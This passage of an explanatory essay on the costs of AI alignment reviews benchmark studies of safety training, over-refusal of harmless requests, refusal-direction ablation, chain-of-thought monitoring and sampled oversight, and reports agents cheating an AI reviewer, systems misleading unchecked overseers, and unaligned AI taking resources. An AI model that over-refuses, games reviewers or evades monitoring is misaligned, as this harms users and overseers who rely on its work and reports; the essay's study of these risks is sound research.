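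An unaligned rival would also have had the reasoning training, so the chat model is the wrong baseline for strategy-stealing. Even using s1.1-32B as the baseline may slightly understate the tax, since a rival could skip safety training and use those resources for something more useful. Those resources were tiny in this experiment, where safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips. Leike's development tax was therefore close to zero, apart from the work of producing the data.

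Alignment taxes are also hard to compare when the methods achieve different amounts of safety. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, while SafeChain only halved them. But SafeChain cut the rate of harmful answers by about 4.2 points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with 1.9 for DirectRefusal.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, this time testing accuracy only on GPQA. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy by one point, or about two questions if they used the common 198-question version of the test, and reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little accuracy because SafeChain's examples came from a related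 model, so their style was similar to the DeepSeek model's own.

These results contradict SafeChain, which reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs. Some of the tests are small, however. One of the mathematics sets has only 30 problems, so the ten-point loss on it after SafeChain training amounts to three problems.

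### Training methods that reduce the loss

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with first studying the alignment tax. Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone after the reasoning training had finished, which gives a model no practice in the skills it already has. Developers have known a partial remedy for this since 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's preferences between answers to produce InstructGPT. This made the model worse at some standard tasks, including translation and reading comprehension, but OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing in further training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from.

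In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to reduce the loss of abilities caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. They found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The survey reports that model merging worked best, though a slight loss remained. Merging averages the model's numerical weights from before and after alignment training, so the result keeps something of both.

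More recent methods for reasoning models change either the data or the training procedure. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. Another takes its safety examples from an existing reasoning model and filters them for quality. Some evidence suggests that safety examples with shorter chains of thought give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, where the shortest examples, those in DirectRefusal, did the most damage. But those examples all contained the same thought, and the repetition may have done more harm than the brevity.

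Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have gone further, "effectively eliminating the safety tax". They train on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step they calculate the small change to the model's weights that would most improve safety, s, and the one that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s · r is negative, they replace s with

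s − (s · r ÷ |r|²) × r

This removes the part of s that works against r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), the corrected change is (0, 2). The corrected change still improves safety. Because it is at right angles to r, a small enough step leaves reasoning unchanged.

Real training steps have a finite size, and for these Sun and colleagues prove only that the remaining loss stays below a bound that grows with the square of the step size. They also calculate r from the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so that the correction removes as little of s as possible. As a result, the method gives the least protection to the reasoning skills that conflict most with safety training.

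They tested the method on three reasoning models from DeepSeek, averaging five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Size of model | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |

These results are much better than those of five competing methods, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2.0 to 5.6 points. But that model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop that isn't visible in its average. Without the correction to s, the score would have been 32.5%, so the correction recovered only about one point of the loss.

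Some definitions in this literature also exclude certain results before anything is measured. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance improves, so it can never be negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out zero as well.

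### Harmless requests

Safety training can make a model less useful even if the model remains as good at mathematics, because it refuses requests it should answer. Sun and colleagues measured this on three sets of harmless requests that look risky. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When they added harmless requests to the training data, the figure fell to 22.3%, though it was 39% on the hardest set.

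None of this counts towards the tax as they define it. The safety scores they report alongside the reasoning results match those of the version that refused 47.7% of these harmless requests, so the tax of less than one point was probably measured on that version. A model trained on SafeChain refused 2% of them, but its average safety score was only 59%, compared with 52% for the model without safety training.

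Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for losses of this kind that do not show up as refusals. They gave the same harmless but risky-looking requests to an aligned model and an unaligned version of it, and had GPT-5-mini judge which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons that the unaligned version wins. They used 1,800 requests, 300 each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

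Developers do not usually release unaligned versions of their models, so Yoon and colleagues made substitutes. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. Yoon and colleagues altered the weights of four large open models to remove that direction, which stops most refusals without retraining. Each altered model is only a proxy for one that never had safety training. If safety training reduced the original model's mathematical ability, for instance, the altered copy probably has the same weakness, and comparing the two won't reveal the loss.

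For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the alignment tax was higher in the other languages than in English. Alignment also gave weaker protection against harmful requests in some of those languages. On the requests closest to the boundary of what a model should refuse, refusals explained most of the tax. Counting only refusals would have missed the tax on the other two sets, where the aligned and unaligned versions refused about equally often but the judge still tended to prefer the unaligned answers. Those answers were usually more practical or covered more ground.

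To check the proxy, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from the same starting point on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One version then got 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. The unaligned version is probably the fairest baseline in any of these experiments, because it was trained on as many examples as the aligned one.

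In English, the unaligned version won 57.9% of the comparisons, so safety training made the answers less helpful on balance. In the other languages it won 41.6% on average. This is the opposite of the paper's main finding, but the altered copy of the larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with 57.4% in English and 47.9% elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues think the safety training didn't take effect in most other languages. Win rates below 50% don't show that alignment improved the answers, because the judge could also declare a tie.

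Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked samples of the judge's decisions. When neither the person nor the judge declared a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. The results are weak evidence about ordinary use, however, because most requests do not look dangerous.

### When alignment training helps

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adjusting how strongly a model is aligned. The method adds one layer to a model and trains only that layer on people's preferences between answers. The model then processes each input with and without the added layer and blends the two predictions for the next word. A strength setting controls the blend. At 0 the model behaves as it did before preference training, at 1 it behaves as trained, and at 2 it moves twice as far in the same direction.

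The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 57.3% | 60.1% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 58.4% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.0% | 59.6% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
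| 2 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 54.7% | 61.1% |

The same preference training lowered Qwen's mathematics score by almost ten points and raised Llama's by almost four. When the training was twice as strong, Qwen's score ended 17 points below where it started, and Llama's only two. Zhu and colleagues describe the overall decline in reasoning as slight. That fits the results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which neither model's score moved by much more than two points, but it hardly fits Qwen's mathematics results. They do not explain why the models differ. Qwen started 25 points ahead, so its score may just have had more room to fall.

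Some of the damage came from the training data rather than from alignment itself. The preference data contained only single questions and answers, and Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen's score on the second question of a conversation fell from 7.0 out of 10 before preference training to 5.6 at double strength. In one conversation, the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars, but when the user then asked for the colours from last to first, it listed popular car colours instead of those in the puzzle. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model more on longer conversations before the preference training, its score at double strength was 7.1.

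Alignment training has produced much larger gains than Llama's. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that this training made small models worse on many tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompts contained no examples.

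However, both comparisons use a raw text predictor as the baseline, and an unaligned competitor could instead train its model to follow instructions and leave out the safety training. The gains therefore show that developers have a selfish reason to make models helpful, but they are weaker evidence on whether the benefits of restricting harmful behaviour outweigh the drawbacks.

Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the tax might disappear as models grow. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the tax depends not only on a model's size but also on its training data and its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each word or part of a word). Amin compared 63 models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, models that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, did worse on TruthfulQA (correlation −0.989).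 Among larger models from other families, the two scores rose together. The size at which the relationship switched ranged from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. Families trained on carefully selected data, such as Phi, showed no conflict between the scores at any size.

Amin calls the conflict between these scores an alignment tax, but the 63 models were base models with no alignment training, so comparing small ones with large ones can't show how much capability a model loses through such training. TruthfulQA is also a narrow stand-in for alignment, because a model could answer every question correctly and still pursue aims its users did not intend.

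The evidence about width has a statistical problem. When Amin divides both scores by the model's width, the negative correlation in Pythia becomes +0.963. Dividing two numbers by the same growing quantity can produce this result on its own. Suppose a small model scores 30 and 40 on the two tests, and a model ten times as wide scores 60 and 30. The first score rises and the second falls, but after division by relative width, the first goes from 30 to 6 and the second from 40 to 3, so both appear to fall.

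Amin acknowledges the problem and offers a more direct test in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. A measure of how well reasoning and truthfulness fit together inside the model fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, but rose to 0.805 with a wider output layer. Although this is better evidence, it comes from one model and does not show that the answers improved.

The evidence about data comes mainly from two generations of Qwen models. A similar internal measure rose from 0.025 in a small Qwen2.5 model to 0.830 in a Qwen3 model of about the same size. Amin attributes this to better data but concedes that other parts of training changed too. Amin also claims to correct 60% of bad outputs in a small model by adjusting its internal activity, but the experiment shows only that 60% of them changed. For example, when a prompt began "If all birds can fly and penguins are birds,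 then", the adjusted model continued by calling the Antarctic a paradise for penguins.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can look for misbehaviour by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, usually with another AI system as a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores about 0.86, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

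OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors did much better when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. It also compared models of several sizes, the largest of which used about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the scores of a large model that reasoned briefly on science, mathematics and programming tests, and it was easier to monitor. Developers can therefore improve safety by using more computation for reasoning.

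OpenAI calls the disadvantage of this choice a monitorability tax. Its size again depends on the baseline. The small model needs more computation to match the results the large model gets when it reasons briefly. If the large model is given that extra computation to reason for longer, the small model scores slightly lower.

OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small but does not give a single percentage for the tax. In an invented example, the large model uses 10 units of compute for each word it writes and needs 1,000 words of reasoning, while the small one uses 2 units per word and needs 8,000 words. The small model then uses 16,000 units per task instead of 10,000, a tax of 60% by Leike's method. It might also take longer to answer. OpenAI did not consider this delay, which could be decisive in a fast-moving contest. The trade-off is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only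 once, and at least one seemed out of line with the rest.

Keeping the reasoning readable may also mean giving up ways to make models more capable. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, uses "monitorability tax" for the gains developers forgo by not training directly on the chain of thought. Strong training of that kind can teach a model to hide its intentions. Developers might also forgo models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that such designs limit what a monitor can see. If these models turned out to be much more efficient, the tax for avoiding them would be large.

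So far, developers may not have had to give up much. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning without direct pressure on the chain of thought did not noticeably reduce monitorability, although much larger runs still might. OpenAI has since released many of its monitorability tests and added results for o3 and several GPT-5 models to those models' safety documents. Other developers can now use the tests to check whether later models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

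### From benchmark scores to growth

It isn't clear how to turn a benchmark score into a rate tax. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved about 15% fewer problems on the coding test after safety training. If growth depended entirely on solving such problems and the loss were permanent, humans who started with 99% of resources would hold about 81% after the unaligned side had doubled its resources 30 times. If coding were a tenth of the work needed for growth, the rate tax would be about 1.8%, and humans would keep 98.6%. If a second attempt usually solved the missing problems, the tax would be better expressed as extra computation. We can't tell from the benchmark which of these cases is closest to the truth.

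Many of these experiments also measure the tax from refusal training, which differs from alignment with the user because it deliberately stops a model from doing some of the things its user wants. Refusals make sense when the user may be a criminal, but humans competing with an unaligned AI could turn off many of them in systems that only trusted people use. Yoon and colleagues' method suggests that this would be technically easy. It would remove some of the measured tax, but not the tax from making sure that a system really is working for its users, which hardly any of these experiments measure.

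Nobody seems to have run the same test, with the same kind of baseline, on several generations of a leading model to see whether the tax shrinks or grows over time. Outside researchers can't easily do this for the most capable systems, because they would need the weights to produce an unaligned version. The figures also leave out delays, such as the time a developer loses when it pauses training for safety reasons.

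The largest omission from existing benchmarks is the cost of aligning systems that are more capable than the people or AI systems overseeing them. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the safety of their models, including small ones with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a person could have checked most of GPT-4o's decisions. Recognizing an answer that helps someone build a bomb is much easier than telling whether a thirty-year investment plan quietly gives control to the AI system that wrote it. To train a system to write good plans of this kind, developers would need some way to judge them, perhaps through cheaper AI oversight or automated alignment research. Without one, the alignment tax could be close to the maximum even if alignment didn't lower the model's score on any existing benchmark.

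## Technical ways to lower the cost of alignment

Some alignment costs arise once, during research or training, while others recur every time someone uses the system. Safety training that takes 15 minutes is a one-off cost, but a model that must attempt every task twice costs more to run for as long as it is in use. Heavy use makes a one-off cost a small share of the total, but it doesn't shrink the share of a cost that recurs with each task.

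Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that costs one cent per task to run. The developer could align it by spending another $100 million on training, or by spending a tenth of a cent per task to have a second model check each one. The table shows the extra cost as a percentage of the unaligned model's total cost.

| Tasks performed | Total cost without alignment | Extra cost, $100 million once | Extra cost, 0.1 cent per task |
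|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.01 billion | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | $2 billion | 5% | 5% |
| 1 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 trillion | $101 billion | 0.1% | 9.9% |

If the model performs more than 100 billion tasks, the developer saves money by aligning it in training. Developers who share a method can spread the cost of finding it further.

Heavy use of a model doesn't reduce the delay from extra training, however. If that training takes six months, the aligned side starts six months late. Developers may also have to pay for alignment again with each new model. If training budgets grow tenfold and alignment still costs $100 million, its share of the budget falls from 10% to 1%, but the share stays at 10% if the cost of alignment also grows tenfold.

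### Training with an inefficient overseer

In *AI control on the cheap*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano argued that most of the cost of alignment (which he called "control") could be moved into training. He aimed for "modest additive overhead", an extra cost that doesn't grow with the task's difficulty or the AI's capability.

His argument allows for an aligned system that is far too inefficient to compete. Say it is 10% as efficient as its unaligned rival, so it needs ten times the computation for the same work. If humans relied on it directly and growth depended entirely on AI, they would face a rate tax of 90%. A lead of 99 to 1 would disappear before the rival had doubled its resources eight times. Humans could instead use the inefficient system as an overseer, to judge a sample of a new system's actions during training. That system learns to act in ways the overseer would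 approve of. Once trained, it acts without consulting the overseer, so it needs no extra computation to run.

In an invented example, training takes a million episodes that cost $1 each, and the overseer charges $10 to check one. Checking every episode would add $10 million to a $1 million training run. Checking 1% of episodes would add $100,000, or 10%, and checking 0.1% would add $10,000, or 1%.

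The system still needs a reward in the episodes that nobody checks. Christiano suggested a cheap measure R, such as the money it earned. If A is the overseer's rating and ε is the fraction of episodes checked, the system receives R every time, plus a correction in the checked episodes of

(A − R) ÷ ε

The correction applies in only a fraction ε of episodes, so it averages A − R, and the total reward averages A. Suppose the system earns a reward of 8 by misleading a customer, which the overseer would rate at 2. If the overseer checks 1% of episodes, the system receives 8 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 8 − 600 = −592 in the other one. The average is 2, the same as if the overseer had checked every episode.

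Rewards that jump between 8 and −592 are very noisy, which makes learning slow. Checking only a few episodes therefore works only if the measure standing in for the overseer's rating is usually close to it. Christiano proposed training a separate model to predict the rating, using its prediction as the everyday reward, and using the checks to correct the prediction. He thought developers could then check a fraction of episodes about as small as the predictor's typical error. The difficulty of training the predictor would depend on how complicated people's preferences are rather than on how hard the task is, so he hoped the overhead would stay modest as AI improved. Developers could also reduce the number of checks by choosing the episodes that would improve the predictor most.

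### What the checks must achieve

The overseer's ratings must capture everything people care about, as far as the trained system can tell. Christiano's condition is that for every action a and any evidence e the system might have,

expected A(a), given e = expected V(a), given e

where V is the action's true value to people. The overseer may make mistakes under this condition, but the system must not be able to predict them. If it can predict that the overseer overrates flattering reports, training rewards it for flattery.

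Christiano thought the condition was realistic because the overseer could work much harder than the system it judges. It might spend several hours evaluating a decision the system made in a minute, and ask equally capable AI assistants hundreds of questions. Such thoroughness limits the number of checks. If one check takes a thousand times the resources of an episode, a developer who adds 10% to the resources used for episodes can check only one in 10,000. The overseer must also be able to judge the work.

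The trained system must also remain aligned when nobody checks it. A system that could tell which episodes the overseer would check could mislead customers only in the others, and collect its 8 each time. A system that does something disastrous once in a million episodes will probably do so about once in training, and the overseer has a 1% chance of checking that episode. Over a trillion tasks, the system would do so about a million times. Even checking every training episode would not expose a system that behaved well throughout training and changed afterwards.

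Christiano expected that how often the overseer had to check would depend on the need to handle adversarial errors rather than on a shortage of information. His argument was informal, and he said it was "certainly not obvious" that developers could achieve such a low overhead.

### The dispute over building efficient aligned AI

Dai thought that efficient aligned AI is almost certainly possible, so he didn't expect anyone to find a fundamental reason why it can't be built. But he expected it to take far more resources and time to build than unaligned AI, for many "messy" reasons. An aligned AI needs, at its core, a human controller or some complicated process for working out human values, which makes it harder to design, program, maintain and secure than a paperclip maximizer. Developers also have to preserve alignment every time they improve the design.

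Christiano answered that he wasn't hoping to get alignment without extra work. He wanted a general recipe for each line of research that might produce powerful AI, which would turn its hardware, models and training algorithms into an aligned system competitive with what the research would otherwise have produced. His slides describe this as a different problem for each possible AI. He first spoke of a constant amount of extra work, but after Dai questioned this, he asked only that the extra work grow more slowly than the work on the underlying research. If it grew with the square root, for example, a project of 100 units of work would need 10 extra units and a project of 10,000 would need 100, so the tax would fall from 10% to 1%.

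Dai objected that separate alignment recipes may not combine. Suppose one project develops a better planner and another a better model of human psychology, and researchers know how to align each. A system that combined the two might be able to plan around its overseer's reactions, and neither recipe would address that. Dai concluded that a meaningful guarantee would require treating all the world's AI research as one project.

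Christiano replied that he hoped to align one technique, then another, then the two together, starting with the combinations developers seemed most likely to use. He expected that researchers who could handle both techniques separately could often handle the combination, though some combinations would certainly create new problems. He added that the programme was unlikely to succeed without new abstractions, meaning general concepts that apply to many techniques.

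Christiano also conceded that some designs might be impossible to align competitively. One was an algorithm that builds a model of a person and searches for the output that the modelled person would rate highest, such as the best translation of a sentence. He hoped that showing a design could not be aligned competitively would persuade people to treat it with care. Dai thought they would assume that some other design could be both aligned and competitive. Christiano thought it would be enough for them to accept that a particular line of research was dangerous, because they could then switch to another or agree that other safeguards were necessary.

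Taylor asked how much of a disadvantage an AI would have if it put a group of people in a secure box, gathered as much power as it could for 100 years, and then asked them what to do. Such an AI would hardly need to understand human values while it competed. Dai replied that rivals would attack the box, and that people can't protect themselves by making copies or moving to different hardware, as software can. Christiano thought that guarding the box would be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware. He also thought that the same protections would apply to people once they could be run as software, but he and Dai did not resolve their disagreement.

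Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a project careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less, than one with the same ideas and computing power that took every shortcut. A single two-year delay against a rival that doubles every year reduces humanity's share from 99% to 96%. If every generation of AI takes 50% longer and must wait for the last, the rate tax is 33%.

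Dai's messy reasons mostly concern the cost of development, so they could hold even if Christiano was right that a finished aligned system might cost nothing extra to run. Neither had measurements, but experiments with AI systems that do alignment research now provide a few.

### Automated alignment researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, argue that a shortage of human researchers is slowing alignment research, because there are far more promising ideas than people to test them. They had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. On their scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two people reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents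 reached 0.97 in five more days at a cost of about $18,000. But the experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was only half a point and not statistically significant.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could mitigate ten problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed ways to train a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents then saw the scores, shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers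 from a stronger model.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues found that the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These methods appear to have a small performance tax, but the experiment doesn't show that it is zero. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered the model's score on one of three tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method could therefore pass despite causing smaller losses on these tests or any loss of coding ability, which Sun and colleagues' safety training noticeably reduced.

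Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero. In a separate experiment, agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

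Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for people. The human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, though, and according to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running repeated experiments for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips used for training. One person working for eight hours to produce an untested proposal would cost $1,200.

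Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic called it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This probably overstates the gain in efficiency, because the early version had already had some training on alignment-related data and production training has to deal with many more problems than these ten. The audit that gave the final score also guided the search, which biases the best set's score upward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

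### When cheaper research labour lowers the tax

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI could help alignment researchers as much as it helps to develop new models. The answer largely determines whether automation lowers the tax. Suppose again that an unaligned generation takes 12 months to develop, aligning it takes three more, and work on the next generation has to wait.

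| Work that AI makes ten times faster | Unaligned generation | Aligned generation | Rate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 15 months | 20% |
| Alignment and capabilities | 1.2 months | 1.5 months | 20% |
| Alignment only | 12 months | 12.3 months | 2.4% |
| Capabilities only | 1.2 months | 4.2 months | 71% |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, the aligned side still falls behind by the same amount with each generation, and the generations arrive sooner. AI reduces the alignment tax only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

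Chen and colleagues' agents could probably do capabilities research too, since replacing the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming would change their goal but not the procedure. AI already contributes to development in general, and Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Cheap AI labour might still help alignment more than capabilities if alignment research is limited mainly by a shortage of people, as Wen and colleagues argue, and capabilities research is limited mainly by computing power.

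Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and developers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. One of their suggestions is to train a model to predict which ideas will work, so that developers run expensive experiments only on the most promising ones.

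Some alignment problems have no benchmark, and agents may be worse at research without a clear score. In a study co-written by Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted by Clubic, agents gave up promising lines of open-ended research too early and neglected outside feedback. However, the study assessed only two papers written by agents.

For such problems, wrong answers from the agents may be more dangerous than no answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then deploy an unaligned system that they believed was aligned, and measure an alignment tax close to zero while unaligned AI controlled resources that humans thought were theirs. More research output could increase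 this risk if people can't check it any faster, because each result would get less attention.

Deliberate cheating adds to the work of checking. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Eight of the 39 involved misleading the AI reviewer that approved proposals. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring itself.

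Automation could also help with checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AI systems to run many experiments on oversight, transparency and detecting scheming (pretending to be aligned to gain power later). If those experiments produced better ways to judge research, people could trust AI with more of the alignment work that has no clear measure of success. But methods for making a new system keep its builder's intended aims could also help an unaligned AI that wants to build a successor.

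## Costs that misaligned AI bears itself

An unaligned AI system can face difficulties that an aligned one doesn't. It may need to hide from people, guard against other AI systems, do business without legal rights, and make sure that improved versions of itself keep its aims. These difficulties slow its growth, so an estimate based only on the alignment tax overstates how quickly humans fall behind.

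### A 10% tax against a 6% cost

Let T be the aligned side's rate tax, and M the fraction of its growth that the unaligned side loses to costs of its own. If an imaginary system with neither handicap grew at a rate g, the two sides would grow at (1 − T) × g and (1 − M) × g. The doublings formula then becomes

odds = starting odds ÷ 2^((T − M) × n)

where n counts the doublings of the imaginary system. The difference T − M is the net gap. The table keeps T at 10% and starts from 99 to 1.

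| Unaligned side's own cost (M) | Net gap | Human share after 30 doublings | Human share after 100 doublings | Doublings until the sides are level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 92.5% | 9% | 66 |
| 3% | 7% | 95.8% | 44% | 95 |
| 6% | 4% | 97.7% | 86% | 166 |
| 9% | 1% | 98.8% | 98% | 663 |
| 12% | −2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | Never |

If the unaligned side bears a 6% cost, humans hold 86% after 100 doublings instead of 9%. The figure is 84% if we count the unaligned side's own doublings, as the earlier calculations did, because its hundredth doubling now comes later. If M is larger than T, the human share rises.

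These values of M are invented, since nobody seems to have measured one. Showing that misaligned AI has problems also isn't enough, because problems that slow both sides equally cancel out. If protecting computers against theft lowers everyone's growth by two points, T and M both rise by two points and the odds stay the same.

### Whether an AI would build its own successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to make itself more capable would often have good reason to refuse. Most accounts of dangerous AI assume that it would go ahead, since greater ability helps with almost any aim. But an AI that builds something more capable than itself runs the same risk that people fear from AI, which is that the more capable system might have other aims and take the resources its builder needs.

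Salib, a law professor, gives the example of a paperclip-making AI that considers building a better one. It could copy its own objective function, the formula that rewarded it in training, into the successor. But if that formula credits a system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for metal. The original could instead tie both systems to a single formula, so that they always score the same. This still fails if the original never learned to value paperclips themselves. Suppose it was rewarded for bending metal into clips and came to value bending. The successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. It would then make more paperclips, but this would be a disaster for the original, which values bending.

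Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that coincided with reward during training but differs from the one the reward was meant to teach. In one experiment that Salib cites, a system in a virtual world earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key let the system open more chests. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

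An AI can read and copy its objective function, but its learned aims are spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

Salib also considers two methods that avoid new training. An AI could make millions of exact copies of itself with identical aims, but if each copy aims to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each will want the metal for itself. Salib expects such self-referring aims to be the default, because training usually rewards a system only for what that system does. The AI could instead run unchanged on faster hardware. Salib considers this relatively low-risk, although people might notice the AI building a chip factory, and running much faster might change its priorities.

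If the problem is equally hard for both sides, it doesn't affect the net gap. Suppose aligning each generation reduces either side's growth by six points, and the aligned side loses another four because its systems consult people. Then T is 10%, M is 6%, and only the four-point difference affects the odds. An AI that forgoes improvement would avoid the six-point loss but give up whatever growth better AI would have brought. If that were half of all growth, M would be 50%, and humans with a 10% tax would gain ground quickly.

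### The order in which abilities appear

Salib accepts that an AI might not hold back if it fails to see the danger or knows how to align its successor. He predicts an AI's behaviour from the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, seeing the risk, and aligning a more capable system.

| Order | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor |
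| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause |
| See the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks AI will probably learn to see the risk first, then to improve AI, and only then to align it. Most people can follow the arguments about dangerous AI, and GPT-4 could already explain them. Few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give humans a chance to solve alignment first.

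If alignment were easier than improving AI, unaligned systems would improve rapidly, according to Salib's table. But people can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. T and M would then both be lower in the growth model.

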